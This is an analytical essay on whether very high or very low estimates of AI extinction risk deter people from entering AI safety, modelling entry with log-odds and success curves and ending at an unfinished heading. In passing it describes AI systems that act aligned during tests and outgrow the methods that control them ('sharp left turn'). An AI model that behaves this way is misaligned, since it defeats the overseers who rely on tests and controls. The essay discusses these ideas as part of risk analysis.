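# When very high AI risk estimates make safety work seem futile: effects on who enters the field and what the field believes

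## Why would the most pessimistic people stay out of AI safety?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm, including ending humanity. Many people joined the field because the danger worried them. The field's average estimate of the danger is therefore hard to interpret, because people's views of the danger affected whether they joined. Outsiders usually suspect that the average is too high, because people who think a catastrophe very unlikely work on something else. But people who think a catastrophe nearly certain might also stay out, if they believe that nothing would help. The field would then lack people from both ends of the range.

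A person's risk estimate, written p, is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In conversation most people call it p(doom), slang from internet forums about reasoning and AI that spread in 2023, when well-known researchers began to warn the public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer that he hated the term but gave his figure anyway.

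### How far apart the estimates are

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI already does real harm, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy.

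Several of the best-known figures in the industry put the risk from AI between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), said in September 2026 that the odds of extinction within a decade are over 10%. Axios reported his estimate in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, along with 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Amodei put the risk at 25%, Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025), and gave a 75% chance of things going "really, really well".

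Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, gave a higher estimate of 70–80% in April 2025. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites an estimate of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Berkeley nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told a reporter 99.5%, according to *The New York Times* (2025) in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*.

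A forecasting tournament in late 2022 gives a better idea of how ordinary participants' estimates vary than the striking numbers given by famous people, who are a poor sample. Narayanan and Kapoor report the tournament's results for extinction by AI before 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert gave 3%, and the middle half of the experts gave between 0.25% and 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

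Some of this disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, the tournament's covers most of a century, and "really, really badly" need not mean that everyone dies. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in 2023 that humanity had about an even chance of irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but he put extinction at only about 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor regard all such numbers as guesses, because AI extinction resembles no past event and no theory yields its probability. They may well be right, which would be a good reason to keep the numbers out of legislation. It matters less for who joins the field, because people act on their estimates even when those are guesses.

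### What an estimate already counts on

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, puts the chance of extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), which cites an interview in *The Times*. Because the figure is conditional, someone can accept it and still have a lower overall estimate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they see a 20% chance that the world changes course and a 10% risk of extinction if it does. Their overall estimate is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10%, or 78%. Soares and Yudkowsky's book has the same condition in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

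Conditional warnings are common, and readers easily mistake them for forecasts. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if it is built "without more robust alignment". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) paraphrased Amodei's January 2026 essay as warning of civilization-level damage without smart and speedy intervention. Both warnings are compatible with a moderate overall risk estimate if the writer expects the alignment work or the intervention to happen.

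So a person has at least two estimates of the risk, one that assumes no further safety work and one that includes the work they expect others to do. Here p, or p(doom), means the second, which doesn't show how much they think safety work reduces the risk. Suppose two people both say 25%. One thinks the risk would be 60% if everybody stopped working on it, and the other thinks it would be 25% either way. The first has far more reason to believe that safety work accomplishes something.

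### Why 99% is a long way from 95%

Log-odds spread out estimates near 0% and 100%, which look close together as percentages. The log-odds of an estimate is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of avoiding it. An estimate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2, 99% has 4.6, and 1% has −4.6, so 99% and 1% are equally far from 50%.

Soares's 95% and Yudkowsky's 99.5% are far apart on this scale, even leaving aside the condition on Soares's figure. They correspond to odds of 19 to 1 and 199 to 1, and the distance between them (2.35) is slightly greater than the distance between 50% and 90% (2.20). The chance of survival is one in twenty under Soares's estimate and one in two hundred under Yudkowsky's. That difference is large for someone deciding whether to spend a career on improving the chance, so "very pessimistic" is too coarse a label for both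 estimates.

### Who volunteers

Worry about AI risk does bring some people into the field. In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the highest honour in his subject, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. According to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Tsimerman was leaving because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and feared that AI could kill everyone. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, writes that he had avoided reading about the risk himself, partly because he was afraid of where the reading would lead. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it.

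He also calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which makes the work attractive. That number depends on the size of the reduction and not on the starting risk, but somebody who puts the whole risk at only 0.05% cannot think that anyone will cut it by 0.1 points.

Few people with very low risk estimates are likely to enter the field. A commenter in *tetlock on low ai xrisk*, a July 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people who try to do good by careful calculation), found it plausible that only people above about 1% bother to become AI safety researchers. The 1% threshold is a guess, and nobody in the thread offered data for it. Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, quotes a fellow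 forecaster who makes a similar point about arguments. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the risk at one in a million will probably not spend years in the field arguing against it. They leave without developing their objections, and the people who remain see a debate that their own side appears to be winning. Sempere does take the risk seriously, estimating it at about 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor put selection first among their reasons for thinking published estimates are too high. They add that newcomers to the safety community then hear the same message constantly from their colleagues. That effect is also a real concern, but it changes the minds of people already in the community, whereas selection would skew the average even if nobody changed their mind. Surveys of the current field cannot easily separate the two. Field, for example, found safety researchers much less inclined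 than academics or industry staff to call catastrophic risks overstated, but his sample included only about ten safety researchers, and the least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Their unfamiliarity with it could be either a cause or a result of their lack of worry.

Some people get involved in AI safety without first concluding that the risk is high. Gowers says he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he does not know how worried he ought to be.

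### The other end

None of this gives a very worried person a reason to stay out of AI safety. On the usual account, the case for working to prevent a catastrophe gets stronger as the catastrophe becomes more probable, so people who put the risk at 99% should be the most eager to do the work.

The most pessimistic people may see nothing useful to do. Someone who puts the risk at 99% has plenty of risk to reduce, unlike someone who puts it at 0.05%, but may believe that no effort within reach would noticeably reduce it. Theory gives this sense of futility some support. On a common S-shaped model of how effort turns into success, one more person changes the outcome most when it is uncertain and hardly at all when it is nearly settled. Most recruits would then come from people with estimates somewhere in between, because safety work would look unnecessary to those with very low estimates and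 hopeless to those with very high ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares are obvious counterexamples, since both hold estimates near the top of the range and have spent their careers on the problem. People who are nearly certain of catastrophe could still tend to stay out despite a few exceptions. Two famous cases are weak evidence either way, because we wouldn't hear about people who reached the same estimate and quietly chose another career.

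### Entry curves, and nine people

A potential entrant is anyone who could have joined the field, whether or not they did. The entry curve, e(p), is the probability that a potential entrant with risk estimate p joins. Entry is one-sided if the curve only rises with p, and follows an inverted U if the curve peaks at some middle estimate and falls on either side. In the simplest version, people join only when they find the work worth doing. The lowest estimate at which they join is the floor, and the highest is the ceiling, which one-sided entry does not have.

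The average estimate inside the field is a weighted average over the potential entrants, with the entry curve supplying the weights:

average inside = Σ e(p)·p / Σ e(p)

Selection bias is the average risk estimate among people who join the field minus the average among all potential entrants. It is zero only when joining is uncorrelated with risk estimates, which would be a coincidence in a field that recruits people through their concern about AI risk.

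Take nine potential entrants with estimates of 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 99%. Their mean is 42%.

| Who joins | Mean inside the field | Selection bias | Mean of those who stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 42% | none | – |
| Those at 10% or more | 53% | +11 points | 3% |
| Those from 10% to 90% | 45% | +3 points | 35% |

With a floor at 10% and no ceiling, the field's mean is 11 points too high. A ceiling at 90% excludes one more person and removes most of that bias. The ceiling need not be strict. If the person at 99% had an even chance of joining, the expected mean would be about 49%. This model uses convenient numbers, and a single absence matters so much because one potential entrant in nine sits at 99%. If most real potential entrants resemble the tournament's AI experts, whose median estimate was 3%, the floor would exclude far more people than the ceiling.

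A commenter in the same forum thread wrote that selection "cuts both ways", because forecasting experts who put the risk above 1% might already have left forecasting to become safety researchers. Comparing safety researchers with the experts who stayed outside can then exaggerate the field's bias, because the same choice raises one group's average estimate and lowers the other's. The last column of the table illustrates this for the nine people. Under one-sided entry, the insiders average 53% and the outsiders 3%, a gap of 50 points, although the field's actual bias is 11 points. Under the inverted U, the gap shrinks to 10 points because the person at 99% is now one of the three outsiders.

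The tournament's two groups differed in their ties to the community that worries about AI. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that 42% of the domain experts had attended effective altruism meetups, against 9% of the superforecasters. Some skilled forecasters do give high estimates: Samotsvety, the forecasting group Sempere belongs to, gave a 25% chance in 2022 of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. But three quarters of the tournament's superforecasters put the risk at 1% or below, so few of them seem to be in the position of the ninth person, who is near-certain of catastrophe and works on something else. If such people are common, they are in some other group.

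## How much can one more person change the outcome at each level of risk?

Whether the most pessimistic people are right to see nothing useful to do depends on their marginal impact, which is how much one more person's work lowers the probability of catastrophe beyond what that person already expects from other people's work. That amount depends on how safety work affects the risk, and the usual assumptions about this give the most different answers for people with the highest risk estimates.

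### A fraction, a number of points, or a shift in the odds

"A 20% reduction in risk" can be relative, such as from 10% to 8%, or absolute, such as from 30% to 10% (Thorstad, 2023, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*).

Suppose one person's work removes a fixed fraction f of the risk, whatever its size. A risk of p becomes (1 − f)p, so the marginal impact is f·p. This impact is proportional to the risk, so someone who estimates the risk at 99% would expect to have 99 times the impact that someone at 1% would. This model would suit work that acts like a filter, such as a monitoring system that stops one in every thousand would-be catastrophes.

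In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) builds an economic model and assumes in the main calculation that spending can remove at most half of the extinction risk. The amount worth spending depends on how strongly the risk responds to money, how large the risk is, and how much people value the rest of their lives. With a one-time extinction risk of 1%, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. With a risk of 0.5% it is 8.3%, so halving the risk roughly halves the spending.

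Paul Christiano split the question in a similar way in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He estimated that humanity loses about 10% of the expected future by getting alignment wrong, then multiplied that loss by its elasticity to effort (the percentage by which it falls when effort rises by 1%). The product keeps rising with the risk only if the elasticity is the same at every level of risk.

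We could instead assume that work lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, from p to p − a. The impact is then the same for everybody whose estimate is larger than a. Gowers's calculation of eight million lives saved has this form. So does the argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad criticises: if 10^16 people could still live, lowering the extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point saves a hundred million lives in expectation.

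The multiplication is correct, but the number of percentage points gained doesn't measure how much work it takes to gain them. In Bostrom's scenario, humanity survives for a billion years. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk in each century below roughly two in a million. Thorstad notes that many people who worry about existential risk put the risk this century at 15–20%, about a hundred thousand times higher. When survival is very unlikely, even a tiny absolute increase in its probability can require an enormous change in the world.

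The remaining assumption is that work lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by a fixed amount d. Write L for the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), and the slope of that curve is p(1−p). Lowering L by a small amount d therefore lowers the risk by about

d·p(1−p)

which is d times the chance of catastrophe times the chance of avoiding it. The product is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends.

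The table below compares the assumptions. It uses invented effect sizes, chosen so that the assumptions agree at 50% risk, where one more person lowers the risk by 25 in a million (f is 0.005% and d is 0.0001). The last three columns give the reduction in risk, in chances per million.

| Risk estimate | p(1−p) | Fixed log-odds shift | Fixed fraction | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.5 | 25 |
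| 10% | 0.09 | 9 | 5 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 9 | 45 | 25 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1 | 49.5 | 25 |

At low estimates, a log-odds shift changes the risk by a nearly fixed fraction, because 1−p is close to 1. Between 1% and 10%, one person's impact rises ninefold if they shift the log-odds and tenfold if they change the risk by a fixed fraction. The difference grows at high estimates, reaching a factor of fifty at 99%. Jones's main calculations cover risks from 0 to 2%, where the difference is too small to notice, so they don't establish what happens near certainty.

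His model could even produce the hump if the removable share φ shrank with the chance of survival. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain probably doesn't believe that money could remove half of the risk. If φ equalled 1−p, the product φ·p in his formula would become p(1−p).

### The logistic success curve

The idea that effort shifts the log-odds became familiar in AI safety through Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. The logistic success curve is the S-shaped graph of the chance of success against its log-odds, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

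In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries, and she asks Coral, a security expert, to help make them safe from fraud. The head of the company, Mr. Topaz, shows no interest in how his system might fail. Amber pleads that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable to the people who need the drones. Coral answers that hard work on a project like this one multiplies the odds of success rather than adding ten percentage points. If the odds against success start at 1,000,000:1, tactful advice might improve them fivefold to 200,000:1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. For a project with a 15% chance of success, she says, it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

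The same fivefold improvement in the odds would take the 15% project to 47%, a gain of 32 percentage points. That is about 80,000 times the 0.0004-point gain for Mr. Topaz's drones.

Coral's numbers are illustrative, and her advice is about choosing between projects. She suggests that Amber might help start a rival company under someone unusually good at security, though she doubts that Amber could find such a person. Her reasoning would support giving up on a whole field only if every project in it were about as hopeless as Mr. Topaz's.

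Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses the same curve to encourage people. "We aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve," he writes in *Success without dignity*. He thinks the danger of an AI takeover could still turn out many different ways, and extra effort helps most when the outcome is that uncertain.

One reason to expect effort to act on the log-odds comes from a simple model in which humanity survives if its progress on safety exceeds the difficulty of the problem. Nobody knows the difficulty, so each person has a best guess and a bell-shaped distribution around it. Their risk estimate is the probability that the difficulty exceeds the progress they expect. A little more progress changes the outcome only if the difficulty is just above that level, which is most likely when that level is near their best guess. If the distribution is logistic,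 a given amount of extra progress shifts the log-odds by the same d whatever the best guess, so an optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about the best guess will agree on d.

Other bell-shaped distributions of difficulty also produce a hump, but its shape varies. With the logistic distribution, a person at 50% has 25 times the impact of a person at 99%. With a normal distribution the ratio is about 15, and with the Cauchy distribution, which gives far more weight to extreme difficulty, it is about 1,000. Some distributions produce no hump. If every level of difficulty within some range is equally likely, each step of progress removes the same number of percentage points. If the likelihood declines exponentially from the lowest difficulty upward, each step removes the same fraction of the risk. The choice between the three assumptions therefore depends on how hard a person believes the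 problem might be.

Economists who study conflict use the same S-shaped curve. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed that a side's chance of winning a war, a lawsuit or an election depends on the difference between the resources the two sides commit. The resulting curve is logistic and steepest when the two sides commit equal amounts. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66 units, and the second side's best response is to commit nothing, which still leaves it a 7% chance of success. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, shows that as the opponent commits more, a side's best response is at first to match each increase and then, at a certain level, to drop straight to zero.

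The comparison with AI safety is loose. Researchers working on a technical problem don't face an opponent who sends reinforcements when they work harder, and in Hirshleifer's example the side that cares less about the prize surrenders. In both cases, though, the returns to effort rise while a side is behind and fall once it is ahead.

Hirshleifer contrasts this with an older formula in which success depends on the ratio of resources. If C₁ is the effort, C₂ the opposition and m a constant, the chance of success is C₁^m/(C₁^m + C₂^m), and neither side ever gives up completely. The hump remains under this formula. One more unit of effort shifts the log-odds by about m/C₁, so people who agree on how much work is under way but disagree about its difficulty still get impact estimates proportional to p(1−p).

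The ratio formula does give a different answer when the outlook is bad because few people are working on the problem. With m at 1 and the difficulty at 999 units, the first unit of effort gives a 0.1% chance of success, and the second adds another 0.1 points. The thousandth unit, added when the chance is already 50%, adds only 0.025 points. On this formula, pessimists have reason to feel useless if they blame the difficulty of the problem, but should feel badly needed if they blame neglect.

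### Aiming at the worlds in the middle

Alignment researchers also use the curve to decide what to work on. A risk estimate averages over possible worlds, some much safer than others. If alignment is easy, the risk might be 1% whatever anyone does, and if it is extremely hard, the risk might be 99%. A project that shifts the log-odds by a given amount does about 25 times as much good in worlds where the risk is near 50% as in worlds at either extreme.

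Someone who gives an 80% chance to worlds where the risk is 99% and a 20% chance to worlds where it is 50% has an overall estimate of 89%. If their work shifts the log-odds equally in every world, 86% of its impact comes from the worlds at 50%, so they should plan for the world to be better than they expect. An optimist who gives an 80% chance to worlds at 1% and a 20% chance to worlds at 50% has an overall estimate of 11%, and also gets 86% of their impact from the worlds at 50%, which in this case are worse than expected. This is a sensible reason for researchers with moderate estimates to work on alarming scenarios.

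Pessimists who plan for the hopeful worlds can slip into wishful thinking. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber proposes assuming that everything Coral has told her is false, since she can win only if it is. Coral replies that someone might do this once in a lifetime, but that people who do it repeatedly end up planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real. If someone makes three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a thousand.

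The middle worlds aren't always the best target. If everybody is already working on them and nobody is preparing for worlds at 90%, a newcomer may do more good in the neglected ones. They would need to shift the log-odds there about 2.8 times as far to make up for the flatter curve, which is quite plausible in a field with no one in it. The problems in worlds at 10% might also be easier to make progress on than those in worlds at 50%. Much safety work, such as training people and building organisations, is useful in nearly every world. If these replies are right, the curve is unchanged, but d, the shift in log-odds, isn't the same everywhere.

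The impact that goes with a given estimate also depends on how much the risk varies between worlds. If q is the risk in a particular world and p is the average of q, then the average of q(1−q) equals p(1−p) minus the variance of q. The average therefore reaches its maximum, p(1−p), only if a person thinks the risk is the same in every world. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% in every world has an impact of 0.25d. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99% also estimates 50% overall, but has an impact of only 0.0099d, the same as someone who is sure the risk is 99%. This person can feel that their work is futile without being especially pessimistic, because they think the outcome is practically settled either way.

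### From impact to a decision

Let S be how much a person values preventing the catastrophe and c what joining the field would cost them, including the income and the other career they give up. On the log-odds assumption they join if

S·d·p(1−p) > c

or equivalently if p(1−p) exceeds c/(S·d). Call that threshold t. Since p(1−p) has the same value at 10% as at 90%, the condition gives a floor and a ceiling that mirror each other around 50%:

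floor = (1 − √(1−4t))/2 and ceiling = (1 + √(1−4t))/2

The floor and ceiling on the risk estimates of people who join always add up to 100%. A threshold of 0.09 gives a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 90%, and a threshold of 0.0099 gives 1% and 99%. Above 0.25 nobody joins, because even someone who estimates the risk at 50% would have to give up too much. Under the fixed-fraction assumption, the floor is c/(S·f) and there is no ceiling. Under the fixed-points assumption, the estimate hardly matters, and people decide whether to join based on what they would give up.

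The mirror image appears with any symmetric, bell-shaped distribution of uncertainty about the difficulty, not just with a logistic curve. But it holds only if optimists and pessimists have the same stakes, costs and d.

On those terms, a low floor implies a very high ceiling, and the floor appears to be low. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe this century would make AI the most important existential risk, and that the exact figure between 1% and 99% changes priorities little. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* argues for safety work using an estimate of 2.76% over 15 years. Supporting a cause takes less commitment than changing careers for it, so the floor for entry may be somewhat higher than either suggests. But if the floor is 1%, the ceiling is 99%, which is Yampolskiy's estimate. Of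 the estimates quoted earlier, only Yudkowsky's is higher.

A ceiling of 90% would exclude more pessimists, but it comes with a floor of 10%, which would exclude most of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. So if people who put the risk at 1% or 2% find the field worth joining, the logistic curve alone would not exclude many pessimists.

The two groups would have to differ in some other way, most plausibly in d. If the floor is 1% and the ceiling is 90%, with equal stakes and costs, people at 90% must think that one more person shifts the log-odds only about a ninth as far as people at 1% think. This could be true, because many pessimists are pessimistic because they believe that current research doesn't address the hard part of the problem, although some people with very high estimates reject the idea that their work is futile.

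Commenters on *Precise P(doom)* object that priorities depend on both the size of the risk and how much a person can change it. One commenter claims that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% both multiply the expected value of the future by ten. Only the second does, because it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, while the first raises it from 90% to 99%. But the two cuts are equally valuable in absolute terms, since each adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival, and both divide the odds of catastrophe by eleven. The same arithmetic explains the symmetry between very low and very high risks.

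### Different costs, and other people's choices

Each person has their own floor and ceiling, the lowest and highest risk estimates at which they would join. Some would have to give up a large salary or a career they love, while others would enjoy safety work more than their present job. Tsimerman's doubts about the future of his subject made it easier for him to leave. The entry curve at a given p is the share of people whose range includes p.

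If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 0.25, the entry curve is 4p(1−p). Someone who puts the risk at 10% or 90% is then 36% as likely to join as someone at 50%, and someone at 1% or 99% is 4% as likely. If the thresholds instead run from 0.0025 to 0.25, with equal numbers of people in each doubling, the curve is much flatter, and those figures rise to 78% and 30%. When thresholds vary this widely, entry drops steeply only at extreme estimates. People who would do the work for its own sake join at any estimate, so the curve doesn't fall to zero at either end.

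Each person's choice also affects everybody else's. Under the ratio formula, one more person shifts the log-odds by an amount inversely proportional to the existing effort. If half the field stayed away, d would double for those who remained and every threshold would halve. A window from 10% to 90% would widen to one from 4.7% to 95.3%, using risk estimates that already account for the smaller field. Some people who would have stayed out of the larger field would then find it worth joining, partly replacing those who stayed away. A calculation that holds the size of the field fixed therefore exaggerates how many people a ceiling removes.

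When people stay out of the field, the risk itself also rises, which changes an optimist's impact and a pessimist's in opposite directions. Suppose d stays constant and enough people stay away to raise an optimist's estimate from 20% to 30%. The optimist is now closer to the steep part of the curve, so their impact rises by 31%. The same shift in log-odds moves a pessimist from 80% to 87%, further from the steep part, so their impact falls by 31%.

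Which effect is larger for the pessimist depends on the returns to effort. In the ratio formula, when m is 1 or less, returns always diminish, so each person who stays out makes joining more valuable for the next. When m is 3, that is true only while the chance of success is above one third. In Hirshleifer's logistic version, the chance of success must be above 50%. When the risk of failure is higher than that, each pessimist who stays out gives the others slightly more reason to stay out too.

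## Does near-certainty of catastrophe really make the work pointless?

Some people on AI safety forums argue that having a reason to work in the field loosely limits how pessimistic a person can be. On this view, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how hard the problem is, nobody can do much about it, and the sensible response is to leave and do something else worthwhile. One reason is that to do useful work, researchers have to be able to try a method, see it fail and improve it, and many of the most pessimistic scenarios rule that out. In a "sharp left turn", for example, an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it in check, and researchers don't get a second attempt.

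Some beliefs about what safety work can achieve do make it pointless, but a person can be nearly certain of catastrophe without holding them. Even the loss of feedback may be only partial. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger expects researchers to learn less and less from watching how AI systems behave as the systems grow more capable. He recommends interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, partly because it could keep feedback available. A more capable model is better at acting aligned during a test, but not obviously better at suppressing internal signs that it is thinking about the test.

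### How hard the problem is, and how far the field will get

Suppose again that humanity survives if its progress on safety exceeds the difficulty of the problem. Cotton-Barratt sets out a model of this kind in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. In his version, people solve a problem completely once they have spent D resources on it, and not at all before. If x is the progress a person expects by the time it matters, and f is their probability density for D, then

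risk estimate = P(D > x)

marginal impact = f(x) × the progress one person adds

The risk estimate depends on all the probability beyond x, while one more person's impact depends only on the probability right next to x. Two people can therefore agree on the risk but disagree about whether to join the field. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, everyone expects the field to make 100 units of progress and thinks one more person would add 0.01 units.

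| Where the person thinks the difficulty lies | Risk estimate | One person lowers the risk by |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 (10% chance) or above 1,000 (90% chance) | 90% | nothing |
| Anywhere from 90 to 190, equally likely | 90% | 100 in a million |
| Anywhere from 99 to 199, equally likely | 99% | 100 in a million |
| Anywhere from 0 to 200, equally likely | 50% | 50 in a million |

The person in the top row thinks the outcome is settled one way or the other, and that even doubling the field wouldn't change it. The person in the second row thinks success is just out of reach. They have twice the impact of the person at 50%, and their impact would be the same if they put the risk at 99%. This doesn't contradict the p(1−p) formula, which assumes everyone agrees on how far one person shifts the log-odds, whereas the person in the second row thinks the shift is five to six times as large as the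 person at 50% does.

Thinking that the outcome is probably settled may reduce the impact of safety work less than one would expect. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) considers the chance that humanity, if it survives, achieves a great future. The research group's best guess is that this outcome is nearly settled already, but allowing for this cuts the expected effect of work on it by only about 60%. The group expects a smaller cut for work on survival. So a strong suspicion that the outcome is settled needn't make the work worthless, provided the person gives some probability to worlds where it could still go either way.

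Few people have grounds for views as definite as those in the table. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt treats a problem's difficulty as unknown if no tenfold range of difficulty gets more than about 30% of the probability. For such problems, he suggests assuming that each doubling of effort is equally likely to bring success. The chance that the problem is impossible then only scales down the expected impact of working on it.

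*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives some very rough numbers for this model. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000–30,000 person-years, and that the Apollo moon landings, including the rocketry that led up to them, took 3.3–3.7 million. It estimates that AI safety has taken between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years so far, with a middle value of 10,000.

Suppose somebody thinks alignment has a 50% chance of being impossible, and otherwise needs between 10,000 and 3.5 million person-years of work. If they expect the field to have put in 30,000 person-years by the time it matters, their risk estimate is 91%, and ten years of one person's work would lower the risk by about 28 in a million. If they instead think the chance of impossibility is 90%, their risk estimate rises to 98% and the impact falls to about 6 in a million. In this example, the impact shrinks in proportion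 to the chance of survival, so a very pessimistic person has much less reason to join the field than a moderate one, but still has some.

The model gives every person-year equal value, an assumption many pessimists would reject. They think alignment needs some abstract discovery that few researchers are looking for, and that most current work won't help with systems much smarter than people. On that view, joining an ordinary research team would be futile, but joining the few people looking for that discovery might be very valuable. AI systems might also do most of the research, in which case the number of human years would matter less than who directs and checks the work.

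### Likely, or out of anyone's hands?

Two pieces from spring 2026 distinguish the size of the risk from people's ability to influence it. One concerns Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is big enough, the expected value of handing over the wallet is still positive. Critics sometimes call AI safety a Pascal's mugging, and defenders reply that it can't be one because catastrophe is quite likely.

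Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks this reply misses the point. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to fix the coin in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is high, at 50%, but the chance that handing over the wallet will prevent it is still minute.

Thornley nevertheless thinks the chance of making a difference to AI risk is high enough to act on. He argues that the outcome is still open and that everyone is within about four personal connections of the presidents and chief executives who will shape it. The connections are weak evidence, because nearly everyone has similar connections to the decision-makers on nearly every issue, and they can't all sway a president at once. Readers also pointed out that safety work could increase the danger, and that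 people in the field disagree about which projects do. A potential entrant has to subtract the chance of causing a catastrophe from the chance of preventing one, and the difference could be much smaller than either.

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of three forum posts, defines losing as passing a point after which catastrophe is both likely and effectively outside the AI safety community's control. The second post lists what has gone wrong since 2024. Companies' voluntary safety commitments seem unlikely to hold, AI has advanced quickly, and the more ambitious research programmes haven't succeeded. Much of the field's talent has gathered at Anthropic, and the US administration openly opposes AI safety.

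The third post still answers no, and gives these reasons:

- Most people who work on AI don't want to die, and would oppose anyone who knowingly tried to launch a misaligned superintelligence.
- The American public distrusts AI and big technology companies.
- Government AI safety institutes and most companies' safety teams have survived, and many have grown.
- Anthropic, which seemed likely to fall behind in 2024, builds models that compete with OpenAI's despite having less computing power.
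- Improvised methods of aligning and controlling AI have kept working on more capable systems than some people expected.

Some of the bad news also has useful effects. Fast AI progress has produced concrete examples of danger, which people take more seriously than abstract arguments. American hostility towards European countries has made their governments more willing to defy Washington, perhaps also over a dangerous AI project.

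Most of these are reasons to think that people can still influence the outcome, so they could persuade someone who accepts a high risk estimate. They aren't equally strong. Public distrust comes mainly from worries about jobs and electricity, and one reader warned that policies addressing those worries might do nothing to prevent extinction, or even make it harder to prevent. Another reader asked what a European leader could do to slow an American company, and could suggest only that the Netherlands stop supplying chipmaking equipment. Improvised methods have worked so far but could fail with the next generation of models.

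A reader of the first post objected to the definition because something outside the community's control may still be within someone else's. For a person deciding what to do, that is a reason to work with whoever still has some control.

### Do enormous stakes rescue a tiny chance?

A small impact can justify a career if enough depends on the outcome. In the person-years example, the person who puts the risk at 98% lowers it by 6 in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 48,000 lives in expectation, so this person can justify the work without counting anyone not yet born.

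A chance of that size is also large enough to take seriously. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent, mitigate or insure against risks of one in a million. Aviation is the obvious example. But airlines run so many flights that rare accidents do happen and safety measures visibly prevent some of them, whereas someone working on AI risk will probably never find out whether their contribution mattered.

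The stakes don't help much if a person thinks the chance is many orders of magnitude smaller. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a winter gathering, observes that the stranger in Pascal's mugging could just as well offer to bring about a utopia as to prevent a catastrophe. If humanity's odds are so poor that people track them on a logarithmic scale, then appealing to how wonderful survival would be is also a mugging. Large stakes also multiply any harm, and multiplying by eight billion lives doesn't help someone tell whether a project would raise or lower the risk.

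### Acting as if the world can be saved

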